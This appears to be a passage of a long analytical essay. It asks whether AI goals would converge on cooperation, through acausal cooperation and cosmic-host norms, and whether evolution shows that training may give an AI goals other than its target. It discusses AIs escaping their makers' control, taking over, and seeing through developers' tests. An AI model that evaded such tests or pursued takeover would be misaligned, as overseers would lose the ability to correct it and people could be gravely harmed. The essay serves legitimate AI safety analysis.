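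The author also replied to the worry that the guards might feel nothing or live in torment. He thought the main features of human experience probably help with survival, so a competent designer would include something like them. He also asked what "torment" means for a mind unlike a human one, and whether every negative reward in reinforcement learning would count. These are fair questions, but his point about survival makes suffering seem more likely, because fear and pain are among the features of experience that most obviously help an animal survive. Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, argues that suffering seems important for rapid learning, so future minds might suffer even without competition.

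### Whether evolution has a direction

Distance gives an AI a reason to make many minds, but not to care about them. Stewart (2000) argues in *Evolution's Arrow* that life has been moving towards cooperation for billions of years, as small units have joined into cells, bodies and societies. Three billion years ago, only molecular processes about a millionth of a metre apart cooperated. Today people cooperate from opposite sides of the Earth, up to 12 million metres apart, and during the moon landings they did so across 380 million metres.

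Cheats make cooperation hard to sustain, since a member that takes the benefits of a group without contributing does better than one that contributes. *The Meaning of Life in a Developing Universe* (Stewart, 2010) argues that successful groups solve this problem with a "manager", such as the DNA in a body's cells or the government of a country. Suppose a member of a group of ten can spend 2 units to produce 10, which the group shares equally. The member gets back only 1, so it does better by not contributing. But a manager that collected the 10 units could give the member 3, keep 1 and divide 6 among the others. Everyone would then gain, and the group would tend to outcompete groups without a manager.

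Stewart writes, "Cooperators will inherit the earth, and eventually the universe." He expects this process to produce a cooperative society that covers the Earth and later joins with life from other planets, mostly without conquering it.

The biologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that evolution has no general direction because natural selection adapts organisms only to local conditions. If winters get colder, hares may evolve thicker fur, but the change stops when the fur is thick enough, and a better wing would not help a fish. Stewart replies that cooperation and the ability to adapt, unlike fur and wings, help in almost any environment. This reasonably answers the objection that no mechanism could produce a trend.

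Stewart's distances are weaker evidence of a trend, because they record only the widest cooperation at each time. Imagine a thousand lineages that all start at the minimum possible size. At each step, each lineage is equally likely to double or halve in size, except that none can shrink below the minimum. After 100 steps, a typical lineage will be about a hundred times its original size, but the largest will be billions of times larger than it started. The maximum grows enormously even though nothing favours being large. To show that evolution favours wider cooperation, someone would have to count the organisms that stayed small and the groups that broke up, as well as the groups that merged. Stewart does make the stronger claim that a growing proportion of living processes belongs to large cooperative groups. But he also says that meandering, halting and backtracking will often hide the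 trend, so it is hard to know what evidence would count against it.

Even if the trend towards cooperation is real, it might not lead anywhere people would like. In the example of the ten members, the manager could pay the contributor 2.1 units and keep the other 7.9. The group would still cooperate, and if the manager spent its share on weapons, the group might still defeat its neighbours. Stewart says he means progress "in evolutionary terms, not in human terms". Nation states replaced tribes over most of the planet, yet he thinks members of tribes may have lived happier lives. Tomasik expects cooperation among powerful agents to continue because it helps them succeed, but he is unsure whether compassion for the powerless will survive.

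### From a trend to an aim

Stewart does not think the trend can continue unaided. Competition between groups drives it, and a society that covers a whole planet has no nearby competitor. He expects its members to go on pursuing what evolution made them want, such as food, sex, status and friendship. Unless people change, he warns, they will build AI to serve these "stone age" desires. His theory therefore predicts that well-informed beings would choose cooperation once they understood evolution, not that an AI with some other goal would drift towards it.

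A trend does not show that anyone ought to continue it. If people have been getting heavier for a century, it doesn't follow that they should eat more. Stewart replies that he combines the facts about evolution with values that intelligent beings at this stage probably already hold. They want their lives to have meaning, and they want the living systems they are part of to flourish. He argues that anything else they did would eventually vanish, so they should contribute to the one process that might last.

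Including a value among the premises avoids the mistake of deriving an "ought" from facts alone, but the argument can then persuade only agents that hold that value. A paperclip AI could accept every fact in Stewart's account, including the forecast that cooperation would spread, and consider only how this would affect paperclips. People may also reject the claim that only lasting things have meaning. A nurse who eases a patient's final week has done something worthwhile, even if no trace remains in a billion years.

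Stewart suggests that the universe itself may be developing, perhaps towards a stage at which intelligent life creates new universes. He treats this as only a possibility, but urges people to act as if it were true, since they might otherwise find out too late to help. But different cosmic processes would call for different actions. John Smart, another theorist of a developing universe, proposes that advanced civilisations withdraw into tiny, extremely dense computers resembling black holes. According to *What can we say about the cosmic host*, an essay from 2026, Smart thinks they would be wrong to message younger civilisations, because this would make civilisations more alike. People who wanted to help the universe develop would therefore not know whether to contact other civilisations.

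Stewart thinks there will be some selection between planets in the very long run, because societies that stay at home will have little influence. This would favour expansion, but a ruthless society can expand as well as a friendly one. Stewart predicts that societies which adopt the aims of evolution will not be hostile, since they will need others to achieve those aims. The prediction does not cover an AI that leaves its planet without adopting those aims.

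### Agreement without contact

Agents around different stars have to wait longer to punish a cheat. The two AIs that shared electricity in the earlier example would keep cooperating if they gave the next round at least half the weight of the present one. Suppose each values a payoff next year at 99 per cent of the same payoff now, and a round lasts as long as a signal takes to travel from one AI to the other and back. For AIs at neighbouring stars, the next round's weight is about 0.92, so they cooperate. The weight falls below a half when they are more than about 34 light-years apart, and it is practically zero for AIs on opposite sides of the galaxy. Much more patient AIs, which discounted the future by only one part in a million per year, would still give the next round a weight of 0.82 at that distance. But patience does not help two agents so far apart that no signal will ever pass between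 them.

Even these agents might cooperate if they followed one of the decision theories that favour cooperating with an opponent who reasons the same way. Suppose an AI whose goal is to make paperclips is in a region with plenty of energy but little metal, and an AI whose goal is to compute decimals of pi is in a region with plenty of metal but little energy. They can never communicate, but each has worked out that the other exists. Each can use its spare resources for its own goal, which earns it 1 point, or for the other's goal, which earns the other 3 points.

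This is a single-round prisoner's dilemma, so two AIs that ignored their similarity would both serve themselves and get 1. But suppose they use the same decision method, and each knows this. Their situations are mirror images, so they will make the same choice. Either both serve themselves and get 1 each, or both help and get 3 each. An AI that takes this into account will help. The two then act as if they had made a deal, although neither made an offer and neither could punish a refusal.

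The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this kind of cooperation superrationality. It is harder when agents only partly resemble each other. If the two AIs match with probability m, helping brings an average of 3m points and selfishness brings 1 + 3(1 − m). In general, with a benefit b to the other and a cost c to oneself, helping is better when

b(2m − 1) > c

If m is 80 per cent, the benefit has to be more than 5/3 times the cost. If m is 51 per cent, it has to be more than 50 times the cost, and if m is 50 per cent, no benefit is large enough. Clever people may not match each other's choices very well. When Hofstadter tried a similar game on his friends, the mathematics writer Martin Gardner called it a "horrible dilemma" and chose not to cooperate.

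*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) applies the idea to an enormous or infinite universe, where even weak resemblances between agents might be enough to favour cooperation. If an agent's decision to cooperate makes each of a billion others 1 percentage point more likely to cooperate, it can expect 10 million more of them to do so. The idea is now called evidential cooperation in large worlds. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which published the paper, lists further work up to 2025 in its *Overview*.

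The phrase "makes more likely" is disputed because an agent's choice has no effect on distant agents and only gives the agent evidence about what they will do. Under causal decision theory, agents should count only the effects of their actions, so an AI that followed it would generally serve itself. Oesterheld accepts that no experiment could settle the dispute. If an AI cooperated with an exact copy and did well, a causal decision theorist would reply that the copy would have cooperated anyway and that the AI would have done better by being selfish.

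### What goals a distant agreement would serve

Oesterheld recommends that all the cooperators act as if they had a common goal, which is a weighted sum of their own goals:

U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

Here uᵢ measures how well things go by agent i's standards, and wᵢ is the weight given to that agent's goal. A paperclip AI that joined might spend much of its time on other things, such as art or animal welfare, if distant agents wanted them and they took few resources to provide where it was. To an outside observer, this would look much like goal convergence.

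The AI's final goal would still be paperclips. It would produce art only because it expected distant agents to produce paperclips, and it would stop if it discovered that no such agents existed. Oesterheld lists this as an advantage of letting an AI work out the compromise for itself. He also argues that people would still need to give their AI good values, because those values would affect the weighted sum.

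If all agents came to want the same thing, they wouldn't need the agreement, except to solve some coordination problems. Oesterheld thinks they won't, because a decision theory tells agents how to pursue their goals, not which goals to have. Yudkowsky and Tomasik, for instance, both think non-causal considerations matter in decision theory, but they have very different values.

Superrational cooperation also need not be good. Oesterheld imagines a game between twenty sadists who reason alike and whose prize is time to torture a slave. They do best by cooperating, because that gives them more hours of torture in total. When all the cooperators have cruel goals, the weighted sum of those goals that they pursue together is cruel too.

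An agent could take part only if it cared about the world, including distant parts of it, and if others could find out what it wanted and provide it using a reasonable amount of resources. An AI that wanted more paperclips, wherever they were, could join, but one that cared only about the number in its own reward counter could not, because no distant agent could change that number.

### Norms that strangers might share

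Agents that try to predict each other may get stuck, because A has to predict B, who is trying to predict A. Critch's solution, in Critch (2023), *Acausal normalcy*, is for them to use proofs instead of simulations. Let x be the statement that both agents follow some norm, and let □x mean that x is provable. Suppose each agent's policy is to follow the norm if it can prove that □x → x, meaning that a proof of x would be enough to make x true. Together, the two policies give

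□(□x → x) → x

Whenever x is true, □x → x is also true, so anyone who has a proof of x also has a proof of □x → x. The policies then make x true. This establishes that x is true if it is provable, which is □x → x. If the agents know each other's policies, they can prove □x → x by the same steps, so both follow the norm and x is true. This result, called Payor's Lemma, avoids an endless chain of predictions.

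The proof works for any norm, so two AIs could use it to agree to protect every weaker civilisation or to plunder every one. Critch therefore needs a separate reason to expect decent norms, and he bases it on boundaries, such as skin, fences, firewalls and national borders. Very different agents can all notice a boundary, so strangers might independently settle on the rule "ask before you cross it". Under this rule, aliens would need some form of consent before visiting Earth.

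A commenter, Wei Dai, asked why civilisations would not merge their goals into one, much as Oesterheld proposes. Critch replied that merging also needs rules, for example to stop an agent from exaggerating its preferences to get a larger share. Dai also suggested that many participants might be AIs whose makers had lost control of them, which makes it harder to guess what they would agree on.

Critch deliberately leaves open whether agents would follow such norms for their own sake. Some might value them as ends and others only as means, and he thinks either attitude can turn into the other over time. But he strongly suspects that AIs would not automatically discover and obey the norms, and he says his argument does not solve the problem of AI safety.

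In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) calls whatever beings have the most influence over existence as a whole the "cosmic host". They might be old civilisations, superintelligences, gods, or the operators of a simulation in which humans live. Bostrom thinks such a host probably exists and may have norms, either because advanced minds come to want similar things or because they coordinate by predicting each other. A new superintelligence might follow these norms out of prudence, without any change in its final goal, because its conduct could affect how the host treated it or the things it cared about. It might also have moral reasons to follow them, but Bostrom notes that it might act on those only if it already had moral motives.

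*What can we say about the cosmic host* describes Bostrom's case as depending on five assumptions. Advanced civilisations must be rational in some recognisable way, be able to coordinate, and have lasting preferences about the universe. Those preferences must give others a reason to obey, and a superintelligence must be able to discover them. If each assumption had a 70 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all were true would be only 17 per cent. Civilisations might instead hide, ignore everyone else, or switch themselves off for billions of years until the universe was cooler and computing more efficient. The essay also distinguishes a norm from domination, in which a rule holds only because a stronger party can impose it with almost no effort.

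### Whether humans would be included

Oesterheld's argument gives a powerful agent some reason to spare a weak one. He imagines an advanced civilisation that discovers a primitive one and could easily destroy it for its resources. Most civilisations hide, so nobody knows which is the strongest. If the advanced civilisation shows mercy, even stronger civilisations that reason in the same way are more likely to show mercy to it. The weak civilisation does not have to offer anything in return.

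An agent that knows it is the strongest does not have this reason to help. Oesterheld describes a long line of players, each of whom can help only those behind them. Everyone has a reason to help as long as nobody knows their position. If everyone knows their position, the player at the front refuses, because no one can help that player. The second player can foresee this and refuses too, and the refusals may continue down the line. An AI that had explored only one planet could not be sure it was at the front. To have this reason to help, though, it would also have to believe that its choice was evidence about the choices of stronger agents.

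Humans might also fail to qualify for help. Oesterheld argues that cooperators can safely leave out anyone who does not cooperate superrationally, since no cooperator would fear being left out by such a rule. Few people make decisions this way. Those who do might count for little, because a compromise usually gives each party weight in proportion to its power. Bostrom lists several schemes, such as one vote per person, per civilisation or per joule of energy, and warns that humans may not get to choose the fairest. If votes went by energy, a superintelligence that controlled the Sun would have about two billion times as many as a humanity that controlled all the sunlight reaching the Earth.

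People could still benefit if distant agents cared about them. An AI would lose so little by leaving the Earth its sunlight that it might do so even if it gave those agents' wishes only a tiny weight, just as it might if it had a little kindness of its own. But those agents might prefer that the sunlight go to something else, such as a civilisation that treated its animals better. Oesterheld thinks many distant cooperators might have a poor opinion of humanity because of how it treats animals.

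Bostrom suggests that the host may care less about the exact goals of a new AI than about whether it cooperates and how easily it is satisfied. Most people would rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 per cent chance of a hundred. An AI that valued every paperclip equally would be indifferent between the two, and so might be harder to live alongside. If AIs that escape their makers' control tend to be greedy in this way and to want different things, the host has reason to hope that humans succeed in aligning theirs. But if such AIs usually end up with the same goal, and they make up most of the host, the host may prefer that humans fail.

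## Evolution selected for one thing and produced creatures that want others

An AI that escaped its makers' control would start with whatever goals its training had given it. Before AI, natural selection was the only process that had produced general intelligence. It favoured traits that spread genes, yet the people it produced mostly want other things. Many writers on AI risk take this as a warning that developers could reward an AI for cooperating and get one that wants something else.

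### How desires came apart from reproduction

In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), Yudkowsky describes a creature that cares only about inclusive genetic fitness. It doesn't need hunger to make it eat, because it has worked out that starving animals leave no offspring. It never uses contraception. A grandmother of this species looks after her grandchildren, but kills herself once she uses more of the family's resources than she contributes.

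Yudkowsky thinks such a creature is possible in principle, but evolution could not have produced it in time. People first described natural selection less than two centuries ago, and animals had to eat long before any of them could understand how eating leads to offspring. Selection therefore favoured brains that rewarded immediate things that usually led to offspring. Eating fruit in autumn helps an animal store fat, survive the winter, mate in spring and have young in summer, even if the animal eats it only because it tastes good.

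When human ancestors learned to plan, they planned how to get more of what their brains already rewarded. Replacing all those rewards with a single concern for fitness would have meant redesigning the brain, and natural selection works by small changes. Humans ended up with what Yudkowsky calls "a thousand shards of desire", including desires for sugar, sex, status, music and the company of their children.

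Selection did not prevent this because different desires can lead to the same behaviour. Suppose an animal can choose between a fruit with a sweetness of 8 and a food value of 8, and a root that scores 3 on both. An animal that wants sweetness and one that wants nourishment both take the fruit, so they leave equally many offspring. Selection then favours whichever desire is easier to build, and a taste for sugar probably takes far fewer genes than an understanding of nutrition. If someone adds a diet drink with a sweetness of 10 and a food value of 0, the first animal takes the drink and the second still takes the fruit. Artificial sweeteners and contraception similarly let people enjoy sweetness and sex without the calories and children that once made those rewards useful.

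In 2022 Soares used this history to predict how AI training would go wrong, in a passage that Jacob Cannell quotes and disputes in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023). Soares points out that apes ate and had sex without knowing that this spread their genes, and that their descendants kept the same motives even when they were clever enough to know. He expects a similar "sharp left turn" in AI, in which its abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but the good behaviour it showed in training does not.

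Soares also suggested thought experiments that people can use to check their own motives. In one, someone offers to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a mechanism that does its evolutionary job better, for example by steering you towards safe places with plenty of food. In another, they offer to kill you and use your atoms to build a machine that spreads your genes as widely as possible. A creature that cared only about fitness would accept both offers immediately, but most people would be horrified.

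Yudkowsky and Soares used the argument again in their 2025 book. *IABIED Book Review* quotes the book's thesis that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, the chapter "You Don't Get What You Train For" uses evolution to warn against assuming that selecting friendly responses will produce a friendly AI.

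*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, on the book's website, adds examples from other animals. It suggests that squirrels hide nuts because they feel an urge to, and plausibly don't know that this will feed them later. Several studies found that they fail to recover more than 70 per cent of the nuts. Beavers plug holes when they hear running water, but ignore visible leaks that researchers have made silent.

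Another page, *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than …?*, applies the point to an AI trained to paint a barn red. The AI might come to like smooth arm movements, approving looks or bright colours, and any of these preferences would get the barn painted. Similarly, people had children for reasons of their own. Few men rushed to donate when sperm banks gave them the chance to have hundreds of children.

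Yudkowsky and Soares also ran an online poll that offered to have a million children born with one of the respondent's chromosomes if the respondent paid $1. About 49 per cent of more than 1,500 people refused. At a price of $10,000, about 70 per cent refused. They equate the offer to 21,739 children, which is a million divided by the 46 chromosomes in a human cell. But a child inherits only 23 chromosomes from each parent, so the offer was equivalent to about 43,000 children. Yudkowsky and Soares advise against taking the poll too seriously, because their followers are an unusual group and some may simply have distrusted the "shady superbeing" that made the offer. The lack of queues at sperm banks is better evidence, since it reflects what people did with a real opportunity.

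### What the argument shows

*Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting* states that if a learning algorithm has the reward function X, the models it trains "will not necessarily explicitly desire X". Every animal is an example, though most are trivial examples because they have no concept of fitness.

Rewarding an AI for X may not make it want X, whether X is good or bad. An AI rewarded for cooperating might come to value cooperation, but it might also come to value praise, a lack of complaints, or messages that follow a familiar pattern, since all of these go with reward during training. So rewarding cooperation would not guarantee a society-like goal. By the same reasoning, AIs that a ruthless market rewards only for making money need not end up caring about money. Natural selection was ruthless too, and some of the people it produced care about strangers and other species,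 though *Human Values Are Contingent*, from the book's website, attributes this to accidents of primate history.

The argument therefore needs a further premise to predict disaster, which Soares stated separately in 2022: if an AI's goals included goodness only in the way that human goals include fitness, the future would not be very good. He expects small differences between goals to grow when a powerful agent looks for the best possible outcome. For most of history, loving one's children and spreading one's genes led to much the same behaviour. But if children could one day upload their minds to computers and do without genes, most parents would still love them. Similarly, an AI that cared about something close to human happiness might find a way to get it that left out what people value. Soares admits that this premise is more open to dispute than the claim that people don't maximise fitness.

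Much depends on how closely an AI's goals must match human values. In *The Standard Analogy* (2024), a dialogue by Zack M. Davis, the pessimist argues that if a survivable future requires 100 bits of exact information about human values, a goal chosen at random has about one chance in 10³⁰ of being good enough, and training that supplies a few of those bits hardly helps. The optimist doubts that the target is so small. In an almost perfect reconstruction of a lost Shakespeare play, a few wrong lines might not matter much. The example of evolution cannot settle this disagreement, because it shows only that people's goals differ from what evolution selected for, not how much difference humans could tolerate in an AI.

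### Three ways to match evolution to AI

Evolution changes genes over many generations, and brains learn within each lifetime. The comparison with AI leads to different conclusions depending on which process corresponds to training. Each cell in the table lists the biological part first and the AI part second.

| | Evolution as training | Evolution as the research field | Lifetime learning as training |
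|---|---|---|---|
| Process | Natural selection; gradient descent or reinforcement learning | Natural selection; AI research and the technology economy | Learning in the brain; gradient descent or reinforcement learning |
| What it changes | Genes; a network's parameters | The gene pool; designs, data and training methods | Connections between brain cells; a network's parameters |
| Selection target | Inclusive genetic fitness; loss or reward | Copies of human genes; what humanity wants | Pleasure, pain and prediction errors; reward and loss |
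| Product | A person; a trained AI | The human species; the AI systems the industry builds | An adult's values; a trained AI's goals |
| Change of setting | Savannah to supermarket; training to use in the world | Before and after technology; before and after superintelligence | Childhood to adult life; training to use in the world |
| Main mismatch | Genes only guide how a brain grows, but training sets every parameter | Researchers have aims and can plan ahead | A baby's brain starts with inherited rewards |

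Yudkowsky and Soares compare evolution to training, Cannell compares it to the whole research field, and Pope compares training to lifetime learning. A commenter on CuriousApe11's *Natural selection vs gradient descent* compares evolution to a search over hyperparameters, the settings, such as network size, that developers choose before training. On this view, culture corresponds to the process that generates the training data. Others compare the inborn parts of the brain to a reward model, a network that developers train to score another network's answers.

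In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, Yudkowsky and Soares themselves point out that natural selection had far less storage space than AI training has. Everything it passed on had to fit into 3 billion letters of DNA, or about 750 megabytes. The 405 billion parameters of Llama 3.1, a language model from 2024, take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, over a thousand times as much. They think this difference makes an AI's goals less likely to resemble human ones. For example, genes could not hold a complete guide to lying, so selection sometimes made people honest instead. A network, however, has room for a vast number of separate habits.

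The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* draws a more hopeful lesson from the same difference. Evolution selected genes only by how well they spread, while developers can specify the right response in billions of cases, which leaves much less room for strange solutions. Both points could be true. Detailed training controls more of what an AI does, but a large network also has more ways of producing the same behaviour.

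### Whether fitness was ever the target

Kaj Sotala, who writes about AI and psychology, objects that fitness is a measure of how strongly selection favours a trait, not a goal of selection. His example is bacteria that selection pushes in opposite directions at different times. Some bacteria make a toxin and its antidote, which lets them kill neighbours that have neither. Once most of the neighbours have the antidote, a strain that makes only the antidote does better, because it doesn't use energy making the toxin. When the toxin becomes rare, a strain that makes neither does better still, because it uses even less energy, until toxin makers can invade again. If evolution doesn't consistently favour any one thing, it is hard to say that people have departed from its goal.

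A critic replied that what training favours also changes. A program learning Go may first learn a trick that beats weak opponents, then lose it once its opponents can defend against it. Sotala answered that training always rewards the program for winning, so it can shape the program towards that one aim. The critic thought the same was true of animals, since selection always favours reproduction even when the hazards change. By then they disagreed mainly about how to describe the facts.

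The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* similarly argues that evolution favoured ancestors who mated, hunted, gathered, found allies and avoided disease. If these were the targets, people ended up wanting roughly what selection favoured. But describing the targets this way doesn't remove the danger for AI. Developers reward behaviour that they think serves their purpose, and an AI that wanted exactly what they rewarded could still fail to serve that purpose.

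Sotala accepts that an AI's behaviour could change by an unknown amount in a new setting. But he rejects the claim that human history shows the change will be catastrophic by default, because people still have much the same drives as their ancestors. The critic pointed out that old drives can lead to entirely new actions. For most of history nobody tried to eradicate a disease, and then people who feared death and cared about others wiped out smallpox. Sotala replied that people from the distant past would have understood the motive at once and might have celebrated the doctors as heroes. If an AI extended its drives in such a recognisable way, humans might be pleased with the results, provided its drives were suitable to begin with.

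*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, an essay from January 2026, argues that human goals are closer to what evolution selected for than Yudkowsky and Soares think. Selection favours the spread of inherited traits, not of DNA molecules. If it favoured the molecules, animals would fill their cells with spare copies of their DNA, but human red blood cells get rid of theirs. Most people want there to be future people like themselves, which is close to wanting their traits to spread. This partly answers Soares's example of children who give up their genes, since those children might still inherit their parents' traits in another form.

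But it does not explain away contraception. A commenter on the essay noted that the number of babies people have is measurable, and is far above chance but far below the maximum. The essay's author suggested that a stronger desire for children might have left people less time to build communities and technology, so that there would be fewer people today. If so, a creature can serve a selection target well without wanting it, which is what Yudkowsky claims.

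### Whether humanity is a success story

Cannell judges evolution by its results rather than by what people want. He calculates that if a typical species of great ape scores 1 for the number of copies of its genes, humans score more than 10,000. He adds that if intelligence usually led a species to stop reproducing, archaeologists might have found the ruins of cities built by intelligent dinosaurs or elephants that then died out. The equivalent for AI would be an enormous success for humanity, even if no individual AI cared only about human interests.

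Commenters on Cannell's essay replied that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whatever happens to the size of the population. Suppose carriers of a gene leave 1 per cent more offspring than non-carriers, but the gene also harms everyone, so that a population where everyone carries it leaves 20 per cent fewer offspring than one where nobody does. The gene still spreads, and it may drive the species to extinction. By the standard of relative frequency, people fail if they choose to have fewer children than they could.

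Cannell answered that selection also works between groups and species, so a gene that destroys its carriers' group eventually loses. He also thinks the exact measure is irrelevant as long as humans do well on it, as they do on any reasonable one. He is right that the result matters more than the motive, since few people would object to an AI's odd goals if it reliably gave people good lives.

But human numbers grew mostly while people had no easy and reliable way to get what they wanted without having children. In many developed countries they now have one, and births have fallen below the 2.1 per woman needed to keep a population stable. At 1.4 births per woman, each generation is a third smaller than the last. One commenter expects this to correct itself, because groups that have more children will replace groups that have fewer. That seems likely if the trend lasts long enough, but only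 because natural selection still acts on people. Developers who had lost control of an AI could no longer select among its successors.

### Learning within a lifetime

Pope argues that the gap between human values and fitness has no bearing on AI, because ancestral and modern people are different "training runs". No generation formed its values in the ancestral environment and then moved to the modern one. Modern children learn to like ice cream by eating it and enjoying it. The AI equivalent would be training one network on old data and another on new data, and nobody would be surprised if the two behaved differently.

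Learning within a lifetime is also much faster than evolution. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in 20 years, while evolution makes only one small change to the population. Evolution never intervenes when someone learns to want something that reduces fitness. Pope says that to repeat this arrangement, a developer would have to build a system that learns by a criterion unrelated to human values, give it about a billion times as much learning as the process that made it, and leave it unsupervised.

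*The Evolution Argument Sucks* reaches a similar conclusion from the fact that natural selection chooses only genes, which then have to build a brain in every kind of environment. A brain could care only about fitness, as Yudkowsky's imagined creature does, but perhaps no set of genes of a reasonable size could reliably produce one. If so, evolution's failure to find such genes would tell us little about AI training, which adjusts the "brain" directly. AI developers would face the same problem if they chose only a network's design and training settings and hoped for good goals, but nobody is trying to do that.

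These objections weaken the comparison between evolution and training, but part of it still holds. Modern children learn with a reward system that evolved on the savannah, including an inherited liking for sweetness, so a trait selected in one setting still shapes behaviour in another. The same could happen with an AI that kept learning after its release, using a reward model or habits acquired in training.

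Lifetime learning doesn't show that agents want whatever trains them either. Many people would refuse a device that gave them constant pleasure and ended their interest in everything else, although pleasure helped to teach them what to care about. A child may come to love a grandfather partly because he is warm and gives her biscuits, but she will still love him when he is ill and the biscuits stop. Her love no longer depends on the reward, and most people admire that. This comparison suggests that goals still differ from the selection target but often remain close to the things that earned the reward. Pope considers lifetime learning only somewhat informative about AI, but much more informative than evolution.

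### What developers can do that evolution could not

The philosopher Will MacAskill, in his criticism of the 2025 book, accepts evolution as a simple illustration that training does not automatically produce the intended behaviour in new settings. But he thinks it is a poor guide to how difficult alignment will be. Evolution was not trying to make creatures that would maximise fitness in unfamiliar environments, whereas developers are trying to make AIs that behave well in them. He lists four things that developers can do:

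- They can watch an AI in a very wide range of situations, including ones they have designed to make it fail.
- They can shape an individual mind in detail throughout training, instead of choosing between minds that random genetic changes produced.
- They can look inside the system with interpretability tools, which reveal at least part of how it works.
- They can train an AI not to want power or copies of itself, whereas evolution strongly rewarded the desire to replicate.

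Jeremy Gillen, an AI alignment researcher, replies that MacAskill has misread the book. He thinks the comparison with evolution supports only the premise that training affects an AI's preferences in complicated and poorly understood ways. The book adds that some of these complications will be hard to notice and repair, and that some will appear only after an AI has thought for a long time, revised its own goals or built other AIs. The prediction of near-certain disaster depends on all of these premises. Gillen thinks MacAskill's list mostly concerns noticing and repairing problems, and so doesn't challenge the evolutionary premise.

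Another commenter objected that the book does not separate its premises so neatly, and that few readers would understand it that way. Gillen took the evolutionary premise to cover only a single run of gradient descent without human intervention. If so, the commenter argued, the book should have explained what happens when developers inspect the results and make changes, as they do in practice. Gillen did not remember the book explaining this carefully, but he thought it mattered little for a general audience, who could work it out from the claims that strange goals are hard to detect and that repairs often fail in new situations.

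Gillen's reading makes the argument more coherent, but evolution then contributes much less to it. The main issue becomes whether people can find and correct bad goals, and evolution is no evidence about that because it involved no attempt to find or correct anything. MacAskill's list doesn't settle the issue either. An interpretability tool that reveals part of an AI's workings may miss the part that matters, and developers can train away only the desires someone has noticed.

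### Selective breeding

Christiano suggests animal breeding as a better comparison, because breeders choose deliberately. He thinks that if people had bred humans for friendliness and willingness to accept correction, those humans would quite likely be friendly and correctable across the situations people now face. If the cleverest of them kept running the programme carefully, it might not break down until it had produced humans far more capable than people are now. Boudry and Friederich, who compared AIs to domesticated dogs, similarly argue that evolutionary processes can be more or less Darwinian, so lessons from evolution in the wild need not apply to a process that people direct.

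Breeding has also produced traits that the breeders did not want. *The Standard Analogy* mentions farmers who kept the hens that laid the most eggs in each coop and got aggressive hens that bullied their neighbours into laying fewer. Researchers who selected insects for small group size expected them to have fewer young, but got insects that ate each other's larvae. The optimist in the dialogue blames both results on a failure to consider what the selection rewarded. If a hen can become the top layer in her coop by injuring her rivals, choosing the top layer rewards injuring rivals as well as laying eggs.

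Breeding can also change traits that nobody meant to change, because one gene may affect several of them. The expected change in an unselected trait y over one generation is

Δy = (G/V) × S

where S is how far the chosen parents exceed the average on the selected trait, V is the variance of that trait, and G is the genetic covariance, which measures how far the genes behind the two traits vary together. Suppose the chosen hens lay 20 more eggs a year than average, V is 400, and the genetic covariance between eggs and pecks per hour is 40. The next generation will peck 40/400 × 20, or 2, more times an hour, although nobody selected for pecking. A breeder who counted only eggs would not notice.

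A staff member at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave the example of tigers, which are bright orange because their prey cannot easily tell orange from green. Selection made tigers hard for deer to see but left them conspicuous to animals with better colour vision. Training might similarly make an AI safe in every way that developers measure but leave it dangerous in some other way. The staff member thinks this is more likely with AIs than with dogs, because breeders start with an animal whose basic nature they already know.

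However, AI training gives people much finer control than breeding does. The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* doubts that anyone could breed an animal to speak perfect English, as language models do. Networks also tend to learn the simpler patterns among those that fit their training data. This makes bizarre goals less likely if the simplest pattern is the one developers want, but it would make them more likely if "do what people approve of" were simpler than "do what is good for them".

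The analogy with breeding also leaves out an important change in power. A breeder can watch how a dog treats children and then sell it to a family, where it will have about as much power as before. A superintelligence might gain powers it never had in training, such as the ability to take control of a country. To test how an AI would behave, developers could give it a little more power at a time, or trick it into believing that it could take over. But a small increase might not reveal what it would do with total power, and a clever AI might see through the trick. It would be just as hard to test how a friendly dog, or a friendly person, would behave with that much power.

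### How much one example can support

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* compares relying on evolution to estimating the casualties of a current war from the average of past wars. The average is useful before a war begins, but once it is under way, even poor reports from the front are better. Developers have now trained many AI systems, and tests of those systems provide more direct evidence about their goals. A commenter replied that evolution was never the whole argument, only one example of a broader point. On this view, a high score doesn't show how an optimised system achieves it, or therefore what the system will do in unfamiliar situations.

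One example gives little support to any particular probability of failure, where "failure" means only that a process for making minds produces a goal different from its selection target, which need not be a disaster. Suppose someone knows only of one such failure, and began by treating every possible failure rate as equally likely. After f failures in n trials, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of another failure at (f + 1)/(n + 2), which is 2/3 after one failure in one trial. It would take 98 failures in 98 trials to reach 99 per cent. Other animals do not count as further trials, because the same process made them all, and nearly all of them were incapable of understanding fitness anyway. The differences between evolution and AI training weaken the evidence further.

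Evolution better supports the claim that a selection target alone is a poor guide to an agent's goals. The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* thinks that aliens who watched early humans could have predicted that their descendants would care about sex, sugar and fun. Perhaps they could, but only by studying how people lived and what their brains rewarded. Aliens who knew only that selection favoured the spread of genes would have expected far more men to donate sperm than actually do.

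People can agree about all this and still disagree greatly about the danger. MacAskill accepts that training does not automatically produce the intended goals, and puts the risk of an AI takeover at roughly 1 to 10 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a superintelligence built with current methods would almost certainly kill everyone. They differ mostly because they disagree about whether developers could find and correct a bad goal in time.

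## What trained AI systems show

Researchers can give dozens of AI systems the same choice and then change the wording, the stakes or the other players, which is impossible with the ancestors of humans. Most recent experiments use language models that developers have also trained to act as helpful assistants. If intelligence led towards cooperative goals, more capable models should have more similar goals, cooperate even when nothing forces them to, and keep behaving well when the situation changes.

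### Whether capable models want the same things

The main evidence for convergence comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They showed 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and asked each model which it would prefer. They then looked for scores that would predict the choices. On their account, the probability of choosing x over y is

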